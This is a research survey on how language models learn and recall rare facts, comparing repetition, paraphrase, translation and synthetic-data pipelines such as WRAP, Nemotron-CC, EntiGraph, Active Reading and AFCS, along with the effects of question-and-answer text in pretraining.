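The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much one exposure to a fact in language B helps a model answer questions in language A, relative to one exposure in A. In 360-million-parameter models, the ratio averaged over both directions was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. At 7 billion parameters, the English–Arabic ratio was 5.9%. Taken literally, the English–Arabic ratios mean that matching one statement in the language of the question would take about 110 statements in the other language at the smaller size and about 17 at the larger.

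These ratios are approximate because the formula assumes a straight line and the true learning curve isn't straight. Still, the researchers identified separate tokens as a convincing cause. They trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens, which ruled out differences in grammar or culture. Even with 7 billion parameters, the value of an exposure in the other copy was about zero.

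They then replaced each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent and kept the Arabic word order. This raised the value of an exposure to 12.6% in the smaller model and 12.5% in the larger one. Doing the same to Russian gave 23.3%. When they shuffled the dictionary, which kept the shared tokens but destroyed the match in meaning, the Arabic figure fell to 3.0%.

Allen-Zhu and Li had a more encouraging result with French. Adding French translations raised accuracy on their biographies to about 40%. The two findings are compatible because English and French share an alphabet, and names like "Edda Thorvik" look the same in both. The English biographies also stated the facts already, so the French versions only had to make them easier to retrieve. Ten Arabic translations of Thorvik's obituary would add ten to the exposure count but would probably do little to help a model answer a question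 in English.

### How many repetitions is a rewording worth?

No study measured this exchange rate directly for rewordings in one language, but two of them allow a rough estimate.

The first comes from runs in which Lee and colleagues varied the amount of text about the documents. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 38.0% accuracy on factual questions after about 100 passes over the originals and 39.9% after about 152. Paraphrases equal in length to 100 passes gave 38.9%. If accuracy rises evenly between the two points, matching that would take about 125 passes over the originals, so one paraphrase was worth about 1.25 repetitions. Auxiliary views of the same length gave 39.9%, so they were worth about 1.5.

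These numbers could easily be far off. The difference between paraphrases and repetition is only about 40 questions out of 4,515, and the paraphrase condition scored 37.7% in another of the paper's comparisons. On inference questions, paraphrases did slightly worse than the same amount of repetition. Auxiliary views scored 46.5% on those questions, compared with 43.5% for 152 readings of the originals.

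The second estimate uses *Kimi K2*. It assumes that accuracy on SimpleQA rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in exposures, as BLOOM's accuracy on TriviaQA did for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. The 1.55 points from variety would then match the gain from 1.4 times as many exposures (10^0.155), and the full 5.18 points would match the gain from 3.3 times as many. SimpleQA is a different test, so the true curve may be flatter, in which case the rewordings would match a larger increase in exposures.

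| Conditions | Value of one varied exposure, in plain repetitions |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase, ten exposures among much other text | About 1 |
| Paraphrase, about 100 exposures, 7-billion-parameter model | About 1.25 on factual questions, 1 or less on inference |
| Auxiliary view, same conditions | About 1.5 on factual questions, more on inference |
| Rewording in varied styles, Kimi K2 | About 1.4 for variety alone, 3.3 including the better text |
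| Varied exposure, intensive training on a small collection | More than any number of repetitions tested |
| Translation between English and Arabic or Russian | 0.01 to 0.06 |

For large-scale pretraining, a reasonable estimate is that one rewording in the same language teaches a fact about as well as one to three repetitions, provided the rewording keeps the fact. The figure is nearer one for paraphrases that only replace words, and nearer three for rewrites that change the order, genre or viewpoint. Ten rewordings of Thorvik's obituary would then teach the birthday about as well as 10 to 30 copies. Once repetition stops helping, no number of extra copies can match a rewording. This happened after about 20 exposures in small batches, and with the biographies that a model could recite but not use. Until then, the number of exposures probably matters more than whether the wording varies.

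## Do synthesis pipelines help rare facts as much as common ones?

Synthesis pipelines tend to raise accuracy more on obscure subjects than on famous ones, probably because models already get many facts about famous subjects right. But a fact can also be rare because it is a minor detail, such as one row of a long table. Pipelines that rewrite whole passages often leave out such details, so a detail with only one source may be missing from the synthetic text altogether.

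### How each pipeline selects what to write

The simplest pipelines give a model a passage and ask for another version of it. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced one called WRAP in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had Mistral-7B rewrite web pages in four styles: text simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They limited each example to 300 tokens because the model often lost information when it rewrote more than that. They mixed original and rewritten text in equal amounts so that models trained on the mixture would also learn to cope with messy web pages.

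Nemotron-CC works in much the same way. Besides Wikipedia-style text and questions and answers, Su and colleagues prompt the model for a concise passage, a passage of extracted knowledge and a list of key information. They also found that longer inputs led to over-simplified outputs, so they cut documents into segments of at most 512 to 2,000 tokens, depending on the prompt. They instruct the model to keep concrete details such as numbers, but in some prompts they also instruct it to condense. The concise passages came to 158 billion tokens, about a third the length of the originals. If an obituary gives Thorvik's birthday, schools and employers, the rewriting model has to choose which to keep.

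EntiGraph, the method in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2025), has GPT-4 list the important people, places and concepts in a document, then write about how pairs and triples of them relate in that document. This produces varied text, but it could easily omit a birthday, because a birthday relates a person to a date and the date may not be on the list.

In Active Reading, the model proposes its own ways to study a document and then applies each one. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an article about a scientific award. The model's strategies included a timeline of the winners, a song made of their names, and associations with familiar people and events. One version of the prompt also tells the model what kind of test to prepare for.

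AFCS, which a team at Tencent developed, makes the selection explicit. The name stands for atomic-fact-conditioned synthesis, and an atomic fact is a minimal statement that a short piece of the source supports. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, describe three steps:

1. A model extracts facts from an article, with separate prompts for tables, lists, numbers and prose.
2. The same model checks each fact against the source and discards those it finds unsupported.
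3. The model writes texts from the remaining facts. These are summaries, rewrites, continuations, and questions to which the fact is the answer.

The pipeline produced 312.7 million facts and 142 million texts from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. There are fewer than half as many texts as facts, so most facts can't have a text of their own, but a single summary can state several facts.

### How long more synthetic text keeps helping

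EntiGraph turned 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of synthetic text, about 350 times as many. Continued pretraining on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on four-choice questions about the documents from 39.49% to 56.22%. Continued pretraining on the original documents alone lowered it slightly, to 38.15%. Training on repeated rewordings of the documents helped, but accuracy rose much more slowly with the amount of text than with EntiGraph. The model without continued pretraining scored 60.35% when it could look up passages from the documents, so EntiGraph provided about 80% of the gain from lookup.

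Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. Yang and colleagues derived a more exact formula from a simplified model of the process, and it fits the measured curve closely:

accuracy after t texts ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of relations between entities that the source states directly, and C sets how much synthesis can add by linking those relations. The linked relations are divided into groups, where μ(k) is the share in group k and aₖ is the chance that a new synthetic text states a given relation in that group. The term (1 − aₖ)ᵗ is the chance that t texts all omit the relation. For 100 texts, that chance is 37% if aₖ is 1%, and 99% if aₖ is 0.01%.

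The sum over many groups rises linearly while the easy relations appear, then logarithmically as the harder ones follow, and finally levels off at p + C. The formula assumes that a model learns everything the source states from one reading. Real models often fail to do this with singleton facts, so the formula is a better description of how synthesis helps a model connect facts than of how it helps a model remember an individual fact, such as a birthday.

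The gains don't seem to come mainly from GPT-4's knowledge. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the text instead, accuracy was lower but rose just as steeply up to the 334 million tokens tested.

Lin and colleagues tested Active Reading on 3,449 SimpleQA questions that have a Wikipedia article as a reference. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on those articles, or on about 4 billion words of synthetic text made from them:

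| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, prompt that describes the test | 66.3% |

The last result matches the 65.9% that the untrained model scored when given the relevant article. Adding more paraphrases stopped helping early, and adding more synthetic questions stopped helping somewhat later, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words.

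These articles make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many other articles, the model recalled far fewer of the tested facts. A higher learning rate (larger adjustments at each step) and more ordinary pretraining text largely solved this problem. They then generated a trillion tokens from 6 million articles and trained the same base model on them four times, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They called the result WikiExpert:

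| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 7.3% | 23.5% | 16.2 points |
| Natural Questions | 29.0% | 31.2% | 2.2 points |
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.5% | 4.2 points |

The largest gain was on SimpleQA, which concentrates on obscure facts, while the other two tests ask about better-known ones. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score above the 17.1% achieved by the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. However, the comparison doesn't include a model trained for the same 8 trillion tokens on repeats of the original articles, so some of the gain may simply come from extra training on Wikipedia.

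### Facts that rewriting leaves out

Wang and colleagues directly measured how many of an article's facts appeared in the synthetic texts made from it. They ran the WRAP and Nemotron-CC prompts on the same Wikipedia articles as AFCS, then gave another model, gpt-oss-120b, all the synthetic texts from an article at once and had it judge whether they stated particular facts from the article. A fact counted only if a reader could recover the exact claim, so "born in 1931" would not cover "born on 14 March 1931".

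| Facts tested | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73.0% | 77.0% | 85.1% |
| From documents with 1–19 facts | 82.2% | 83.5% | 90.3% |
| From documents with 20–99 facts | 82.6% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| From documents with 100 or more facts | 61.2% | 66.5% | 82.5% |
| List and table entries | 72.9% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| Secondary people, places and organizations | 73.4% | 79.9% | 83.6% |
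| Precise dates and times | 72.5% | 78.1% | 80.8% |

WRAP and Nemotron-CC lose the most in documents with 100 or more facts. Fewer than one article in 20 has that many, but those articles probably hold a large share of all facts, since the average article has 46.7 facts and the median only 18. The researchers read 200 of the missing facts and found three common kinds: names mentioned in passing, individual rows of lists and tables, and dates that the rewriting model had shortened to a year. Shortening dates this way would remove Thorvik's birthday even from a text mostly about Thorvik.

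AFCS's lead may be somewhat exaggerated. Its extractor missed 12.4% of the facts in a check of 500 articles. If the facts for the coverage test came from the same extractor, the test would have left out the facts it missed. Wang and colleagues also report coverage for articles that contain only prose, but the figures for WRAP and Nemotron-CC match those for all articles to the decimal. Such a match is unlikely if the prose-only articles were measured separately, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from tables and lists. The drop in fact-dense documents is large enough that it is probably real.

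### Gains by popularity

To see whether the differences affect what models know, Wang and colleagues continued the pretraining of two base models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens from each pipeline. PopQA is a set of short questions about entities of varying popularity. These are the results by the entity's monthly Wikipedia page views:

| Model size | Monthly views | Questions | Base model | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
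|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0–100 | 1,399 | 25.1% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| 7 billion | 100–1,000 | 5,791 | 11.6% | 14.7% | 14.7% | 20.6% |
| 7 billion | 1,000–10,000 | 4,259 | 19.6% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 26.1% |
| 7 billion | Over 10,000 | 2,807 | 50.6% | 48.7% | 51.1% | 49.9% |
| 32 billion | 0–100 | 1,399 | 28.6% | 32.6% | 34.2% | 40.3% |
| 32 billion | 100–1,000 | 5,791 | 16.0% | 19.0% | 19.6% | 26.6% |
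| 32 billion | 1,000–10,000 | 4,259 | 29.0% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 32 billion | Over 10,000 | 2,807 | 56.7% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 58.1% |

All three pipelines helped more with the least viewed entities than with the most viewed ones. The gap between the most and least viewed entities, in percentage points, changed as follows:

| | Base model | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, 7 billion parameters | 25.5 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 11.7 |
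| Reduction | | 36% | 27% | 54% |
| Gap, 32 billion parameters | 28.1 | 26.5 | 25.1 | 17.8 |
| Reduction | | 6% | 11% | 37% |

WRAP's 36% slightly overstates its benefit, because 1.9 of the 9.3 points come from worse performance on the most viewed entities. In the larger model, WRAP and Nemotron-CC helped popular and obscure entities almost equally, and only AFCS clearly helped the obscure ones more.

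The size of these reductions depends on which group counts as rare, because the base model's accuracy doesn't rise steadily with page views. The 7-billion-parameter model was more than twice as accurate on the least viewed entities as on those with 100 to 1,000 views, perhaps because the questions about the least viewed ones are easier to guess. If the 100–1,000 group counts as rare instead, WRAP, Nemotron-CC and AFCS reduce the gap by 13%, 7% and 25% in the smaller model, and by 1%, 2% and 23% in the larger one. AFCS still reduces the gap most, but the size of its reduction is less certain than its advantage over the other two.

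Page views are also only a proxy for frequency, and Gottesman and colleagues found that they predict knowledge less well than joint mentions do. All of these entities are prominent enough to have page-view counts, so the results may not hold for people like Edda Thorvik, whom only a local newspaper mentions.

### Coverage, repetition and variety

AFCS differs from the other pipelines in several ways at once, so Wang and colleagues ran further versions with the same base model and the same 20 billion training tokens. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

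| Training text | SimpleQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.63% | 23.06% |
| EntiGraph, adapted to Wikipedia | 3.91% | 23.53% |
| AFCS, questions about half of the facts | 4.77% | 24.84% |
| Original Wikipedia articles | 3.90% | 25.23% |
| AFCS, one question per fact | 4.90% | 25.72% |
| WRAP | 3.99% | 25.74% |
| Nemotron-CC | 3.99% | 26.42% |
| AFCS, several questions per fact | 5.32% | 27.03% |
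| AFCS, all formats | 5.63% | 29.80% |

As a control, Wang and colleagues trained on the original Wikipedia articles again, which raised the PopQA score by 2.17 points. That is most of WRAP's gain of 2.68 points but only a third of AFCS's 6.74. They didn't split this control by page views, so some of the narrowing in the gap, especially for WRAP and Nemotron-CC, could come from training on Wikipedia again rather than from rewriting it.

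Discarding half of the facts cut the gain over the base model by slightly more than half, from 3.97 to 1.78 points, even though the remaining facts got more questions each. We would expect this if a model mainly learns the facts that its training text states. Limiting each fact to one question reduced the gain by 1.31 points, which fits the earlier evidence that varied wording helps. Adding summaries, rewrites and continuations increased the gain by another 2.77 points, a larger effect than either of the other changes.

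Coverage therefore matters, but it isn't the only factor. In another version, the model wrote from chunks of an article instead of single facts. That version covered fewer list entries, secondary entities and precise dates than Nemotron-CC, but scored a point higher on PopQA.

Lin and colleagues conclude that coverage isn't the main reason some of their methods teach the model more than others. They checked whether the synthetic texts contained the answers to 100 test questions. Coverage was similar across methods, and most questions were answerable once a method had produced 75 texts per source document. The synthetic questions and answers had the highest coverage, yet they taught the model less than Active Reading did. Active Reading's texts shared less wording with one another, which Lin and colleagues think explains the difference.

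These findings may be compatible because the pipelines generated very different amounts of text. AFCS produced about 2,900 tokens per Wikipedia article, while Active Reading produced about 170,000 in its largest run. With enough text, most methods will probably mention a given fact eventually, but with only a few thousand tokens per article, a fact that the model skips at first may never appear. The amount of text may also explain EntiGraph's poor result here, since the original EntiGraph experiment produced about 1.7 million tokens per document.

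Even AFCS left most facts unlearned. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and found that their Wikipedia articles contained the answers to 555. If AFCS covered about 85% of those, its training text contained the answers to about 47% of all the questions. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 6.17% correctly. At this scale, far more of the answers in the articles are lost because the model doesn't learn or recall them than because AFCS omits them.

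Wang and colleagues also tested AFCS in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text. They replaced 5 billion of 100 billion general tokens with AFCS text:

| Test | General text only | With 5% AFCS text |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 3.68% | 4.36% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 4.02% | 4.69% |
| PopQA | 23.18% | 26.06% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 28.07% | 32.14% |
| Average of 12 general tests | 68.24 | 69.33 |

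The swap improved factual accuracy without an obvious drop in overall performance. But scores fell on five of the 12 general tests, by up to 2.8 points, and nearly half of the average gain came from one sentence-completion test. The experiment had no control with 5 billion tokens of original Wikipedia text, so it shows that adding AFCS text helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the synthesis.

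### How a fact with one source disappears

Omissions affect rare facts more because common facts have other chances to survive. Suppose a developer trains a model only on synthetic text, and the synthetic versions of each document omit 27% of its facts, as WRAP's did. If Thorvik's birthday appears in one document, there is a 27% chance that it vanishes from the training text. A fact with eight sources vanishes only if the pipeline omits it all eight times. If the omissions are independent, the probability is:

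0.27⁸ ≈ 0.000028, or about 1 in 35,000

The table shows the same calculation for other source counts and coverage rates:

| Sources | WRAP, all documents (27% omitted) | WRAP, documents with 100+ facts (38.8% omitted) | AFCS, all documents (14.9% omitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 39% | 15% |
| 2 | 7.3% | 15% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 0.003% | 0.05% | 0.00002% |

Pipelines therefore reduce the number of singletons in two ways. They repeat some, which helps a model remember them, and drop others, which a model then can't learn, just as it can't learn facts that were never in any document. In the earlier invented example, 15% of questions concerned singleton facts. If a pipeline dropped 27% of those facts, the model would have to guess on about 4% of all questions, on top of the guesses that the singleton bound already implies.

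Models tend to leave out the same kinds of detail, so real omissions aren't independent. The 27% is the share of facts missing from all four of WRAP's styles. If the styles had omitted facts independently, each would have had to omit 72% of them to produce that figure. Each style probably omits far fewer, but often the same ones. More rewriting with similar prompts would then recover fewer facts than the calculation suggests. The same problem could affect facts with several sources, if every source mentions them only in passing.

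Keeping the original documents in the training text prevents facts from being lost completely. Maini and colleagues did this, as does Nemotron-CC. A birthday that the rewriting model omits then still appears once, but it becomes rarer relative to the facts that the rewriting model keeps, and it doesn't benefit from repetition.

### Errors that the rewriting model adds

Rewriting models also add false statements. For EntiGraph, the researchers read 150 random sentences from the synthetic text. About half were subjective, and the source documents supported 94.4% of the rest. That leaves about 4 unsupported sentences out of 70, and the 95% confidence interval for the unsupported rate is roughly 1% to 11%. Most of the sources were simple stories and articles, and the researchers expect more errors with harder material such as research papers.

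A pipeline that gives the model more freedom can produce more errors. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, trained a model on pairs of similar web documents so that it could write a new document related to any given one, with no instruction to stay faithful. One source was a review of coffee houses in San Diego that complained about the baristas at Café Lestat. A synthetic version praised the café's baristas as amazing. Automated checks of 10,000 documents from each source gave these error rates:

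| Documents | Share with a factual error |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, 3 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens of source text | 15.1% |
| Synthetic, 3 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens of source text | 8.7% |
| Synthetic, 6 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens of source text | 6.5% |
| Real web documents | 1.8% |

These rates aren't directly comparable with EntiGraph's, because a long document counts as wrong if it contains a single error. They suggest that better generators make fewer mistakes, although even the best one here had an error rate more than three times that of real documents.

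A rewriting model may sometimes correct errors in its source. Maini and colleagues found their largest improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A model trained only on rewritten text scored 44.0%, while no model trained on ordinary text scored above 38.9%. They suggest that the rewriting model corrected misconceptions. Such corrections mostly help with well-known facts. A rewriting model that has never come across Thorvik can't tell that the newspaper misprinted the birthday, so it will copy the mistake into every version.

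How an error spreads depends on when it occurs. Suppose a pipeline writes ten texts about Thorvik's birthday, and its model gets the date wrong 5% of the time. If the pipeline rewrites the obituary ten times, each version has its own 5% chance of an error. The chance that at least six of the ten are wrong is about 1 in 360,000, and the wrong versions would probably give different dates. If the pipeline instead extracts the date first and then writes ten texts from it, there is a 5% chance that all ten give the same wrong date. Both pipelines produce the same number of false statements on average, but a model trained on the texts is much more likely to learn a wrong date when all ten repeat it. Correct statements from other sources can outweigh the error, but a singleton has no other sources.

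This is why AFCS checks facts before it writes from them. In the check of 500 articles, 5.9% of extracted facts were wrong or unverifiable. Across 312.7 million facts, that would be about 18 million, less any that the checking step removed. But leaving out the step barely changed the results, and the PopQA score was 29.77% without it and 29.80% with it. This doesn't show the errors are harmless, because the tests count only correct answers. If a model used to give one wrong birthday for Thorvik and now confidently gives another, its score stays the same.

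There is some direct evidence that models memorize false statements written by a model, but it comes from a later stage of training. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning on factual questions, in which a model writes out its reasoning and is rewarded if the final answer is correct. The reward reinforces the whole text, including any false statements in it. They turned those statements into multiple-choice questions and tracked how often six models chose the false answers. Recall of the reinforced falsehoods rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for falsehoods from questions the models didn't train on. It rose almost as much when the model had retracted the false statement later in the same text.

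Pretraining doesn't use rewards, and the text usually comes from a different model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But pretraining also makes every statement in a text, true or false, more probable. A synthetic passage that mentions a wrong date to correct it could therefore teach the wrong date.

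## Does question-and-answer text in pretraining make facts easier to recall?

Question-and-answer text in pretraining makes facts easier to recall, including facts that none of the questions cover. It repeats facts, so the model sees them more often, and it gives the model practice at producing stored facts on request. This practice carries over from one fact to another, so questions about Einstein and Curie could help a model answer a question about Edda Thorvik. But higher scores on questions after this training may mean that the model knows more, or only that it is more familiar with the format.

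### Questions during pretraining and after it

A model has stored a fact if at least one prompt makes it produce the fact. Retrieving the fact in response to a different prompt is a separate ability. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on one biography per person, with no questions, and then trained them on questions about half of the people. The models learned those answers almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half.

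When the researchers mixed the same kind of questions into pretraining, still with one biography per person, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%. It was 77.7% with more natural biographies written by a Llama model.

The mixed models first learned the answers to the questions, then the biographies of the people in those questions. They learned the other people's biographies later, and only then could they answer questions about those people. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student preparing for an exam from past papers. Early questions probably push the model to attach facts to names, as shuffled biographies do, and it then stores the other biographies the same way. Questions introduced after pretraining are too late to change how the model stored the biographies.

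The 86.6% figure is probably too optimistic for real pretraining. The mixture contained four question entries for every biography entry, and a higher share of questions gave better results. By comparison, the original Llama model took only 2% of its training tokens from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested the order of training on Llama 2, which had already read a large amount of ordinary text. They taught it Wikipedia articles about 256 films from 2023, using questions about other films as practice. These are the shares of questions about the 256 films that the models answered exactly right:

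| Training | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Articles and practice questions mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions with their own articles, then the 256 articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| None, but with the relevant article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

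Practice questions helped much more when they came before the new articles. A round of questions alone before the combined practice raised the smaller model's score further, to 48.1%. But practice questions without their articles hardly helped that model, which scored 28.6%. The model seems to need examples of how a question relates to the prose that answers it.

Forgetting doesn't explain the weak result for late questions. Repeating the 256 articles alongside the late questions gave an accuracy of 30.2%, almost the same as without the repetition.

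Unlike Allen-Zhu and Li's models, Llama 2 could answer some questions without extra training on questions and answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its pretraining text already contained them. If so, a developer who adds questions and answers to web pages is increasing the amount of this training rather than introducing it.

The benefit also carried over to new subjects. The smaller model answered 36.9% of the film questions correctly when practice on other topics came first, compared with 23.6% when it came last. On 93 similar questions from real Google users, early practice raised accuracy from 21.5% to 29.0%, a gain of only about seven questions. This was half the 15-point gain on the main test, where a language model had written both the practice and test questions. Some of the larger gain could therefore come from familiarity with that model's style of question.

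### Experiments with invented capitals

In these studies, the practice might also have helped the models store the new facts. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* separates the two effects more cleanly. The researchers invented 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals and trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages:

1. One copy of the model learned 1,000 of the pairs only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another copy learned the same pairs in five forms: the statement, a labelled entry ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and an instruction to name the capital.
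2. Both copies then received identical training on the other 1,000 pairs, written only as statements. They saw each new fact about eleven times, mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text.

Because the second stage was identical, any difference in how the copies retrieved the new facts had to come from the first. These are the shares of 300 new capitals that the models produced exactly, averaged over eight runs:

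| Prompt | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital city of X is" | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| "The city that is the capital of X is" | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X capital:" | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had stored the capitals, but the first couldn't produce any of them as a list entry. Repeating the experiment with currencies, populations, founders and birth years again produced a large difference on list-style prompts.

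They also ran a version of the experiment to measure how much practice a model needs. Stage one contained only statements, and some of the new facts in stage two also appeared in the other request forms. The two prompts in the table never appeared in training.

| New facts also written as requests | "- Capital of X:" | "The capital of X:" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 12.2% | 50.8% |
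| 5% | 38.1% | 71.8% |
| 20% | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| 100% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| 5%, as paraphrased statements instead | 0.3% | 6.2% |

In the 0% to 20% rows, all 300 tested facts appeared only as statements. Writing just ten of the other facts as requests let the model list about one capital in eight. In the 100% row, the tested facts were also written as requests, so that score includes direct practice on them. Paraphrased statements also varied the wording but barely helped, so for this task the kind of variation mattered more than the amount.

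### Could something else explain the gap?

The two copies gave the correct capital almost the same probability after a statement, which suggests that the first copy had learned the new facts about as well as the second. The first copy's score on the list prompt stayed at 0.0% even with four times as much training on the new facts.

Alternatively, the five-form copy may have learned something useful about capitals in stage one. To test this, the researchers gave every country in the practice data another country's capital. The model still retrieved 63.9% of the new capitals from the list prompt. After practice on currencies instead, it retrieved 90.0%. So the model can learn how to answer a type of request from text that contains no information about the facts it will need.

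The result also held for two new sets of invented facts and three other models. With practice, Llama 3.2 1B's score on the list prompt rose from 4.8% to 99.7%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 60.3% without practice. According to the paper, the effect depends on what a model has already learned about a form of request during pretraining.

To find where retrieval fails, the researchers changed the end of the prompt. Replacing the colon in "- Capital of X:" with "is" raised the first copy's score from 0.0% to 94.8%. They then kept the colon but replaced the model's internal state just before the answer with its state after "The capital of X is". The score rose to 96.3%, or 95.1% when the state came from a prompt about another country. The opposite replacement reduced accuracy on the statement prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%. This is strong evidence that the model had stored the capitals even when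 it failed to give them, and that the last few words of the prompt determined whether it could retrieve them.

The same state also matters during learning. In another run, the model trained on the same statements while its internal state was shifted towards the one that other request forms produce. With the shift removed before the test, the score on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% for a random shift. This fits the finding that practice works best before a model learns the facts.

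The experiment gives weaker evidence about how far practice carries over to new kinds of request. The list prompt "- Capital of X:" differs from one of the practice forms only by a hyphen. Recall improved much less on the two prompts least like the practice forms, "X capital:" and "X's capital is". Retrieval practice seems to transfer easily between facts but poorly between prompt forms, at least in small models that learn invented facts through fine-tuning. If so, a pipeline that writes every question in the same way would mainly improve recall for questions written that way.

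### What a low score on a frequency curve means

Kandpal and colleagues tested models with trivia questions, so their curve reflects both whether a model stored a fact and whether it could retrieve it. In the test with invented capitals, after about eleven exposures, accuracy was 0.0% with the list prompt and 99.5% with another prompt. A researcher who used only the list prompt might conclude that eleven exposures teach the model nothing. A low score on rare facts may likewise reflect too little practice at retrieval rather than missing knowledge.

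Practice that helps with all facts equally would raise the whole curve but wouldn't explain its slope. But common facts probably also appear more often in quizzes and FAQs, while Thorvik's birthday appears only in an obituary. This could make the curve steeper. We can't tell how much steeper from Kandpal and colleagues' document counts, because the counts don't separate documents that state a fact from those that ask about it.

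Lack of practice with questions is less likely to explain why the newest models fail to recall facts. Calderon and colleagues found that these models store most obscure Wikipedia facts but often can't recall them. They also compared two wordings of each question, one close to the article's and one more natural, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests across 13 models. Since the newest models can handle ordinary questions in either wording, something else probably makes rare facts harder for them to retrieve.

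Sampling many answers to the same question can also reveal knowledge that a single answer misses. Wang and colleagues did this with SimpleQA Verified, using the 7-billion-parameter models they had trained on text from different pipelines:

| Training text | One answer correct | At least one of 64 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.95% | 29.6% |
| WRAP | 4.22% | 34.5% |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.16% | 34.4% |
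| AFCS | 6.17% | 37.5% |

WRAP improved the single-answer score by only 0.3 points but the 64-answer score by 4.9. The single-answer test therefore showed almost no benefit from its text, although the model had become noticeably more likely to give the right answer at least once in 64 attempts. Some of these successes will be lucky guesses, since 64 attempts can cover many of the plausible years for an event. The 64-answer score is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how many facts each one has stored.

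### Why questions alone are not the best format

Wang and colleagues got lower scores from question-only text than from a mixture of formats, which suggests that retrieval practice is not the only thing that matters. Lee and colleagues found that textbooks, blogs and forum-style answers worked about equally well, and that mixing them helped slightly.

Niklaus and colleagues compared formats by training models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Models trained only on lists of frequently asked questions averaged 13.12 points across 12 tests, below the 13.77 for ordinary web text from DCLM. Models trained on half question lists and half ordinary web text averaged 14.45. Adding the web text mainly restored performance on tests of everyday language and common sense.

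Variety within a format also seems to matter. In the same study, models learned more from mathematical word problems written by SmolLM2 than from those written by Qwen 3, even though Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 and only 68% of SmolLM2's texts contained a complete solution. In a sample of 10,000 texts from each model, 7,619 of Qwen 3's began with the same word, while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. The researchers think this repetition made Qwen 3's text less useful, although the two models' texts also differed in other ways.

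Generating questions and answers is also an inefficient way to produce a large amount of text. *Continually self-improving AI* describes a version of the EntiGraph experiment in which a model repeatedly turned the source articles into questions and answers. This produced 28 million tokens, compared with EntiGraph's 455 million, and the paper attributes the inefficiency to the questions being short.

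Finally, question text can teach unwanted habits. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports two problems with pairs generated from search queries. Some answers settled on one meaning of an ambiguous question, such as a Russian query about crows that could concern either the number of eggs or the time they take to hatch. Others followed a fixed template, giving dates of birth and death when the question asked only for someone's age. A model that learns this template might supply a date it doesn't know, so the extra detail could lead to hallucination. (Answers that decline to give a fact would teach a different habit.)

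### Knowledge or familiarity with the test?

The largest gains from structured text don't always involve stored facts. Niklaus and colleagues found that rewriting web pages as tables raised scores on SQuAD v2 by 18.7 points. Each SQuAD v2 question comes with a passage, so a model can find the answer without having stored it. The researchers' prompt also called for a question and answer after each table, which is close to the layout of the test. But the score on HellaSwag, where the task is to find a sensible continuation of a text, fell from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better training text with text that resembles the tests.

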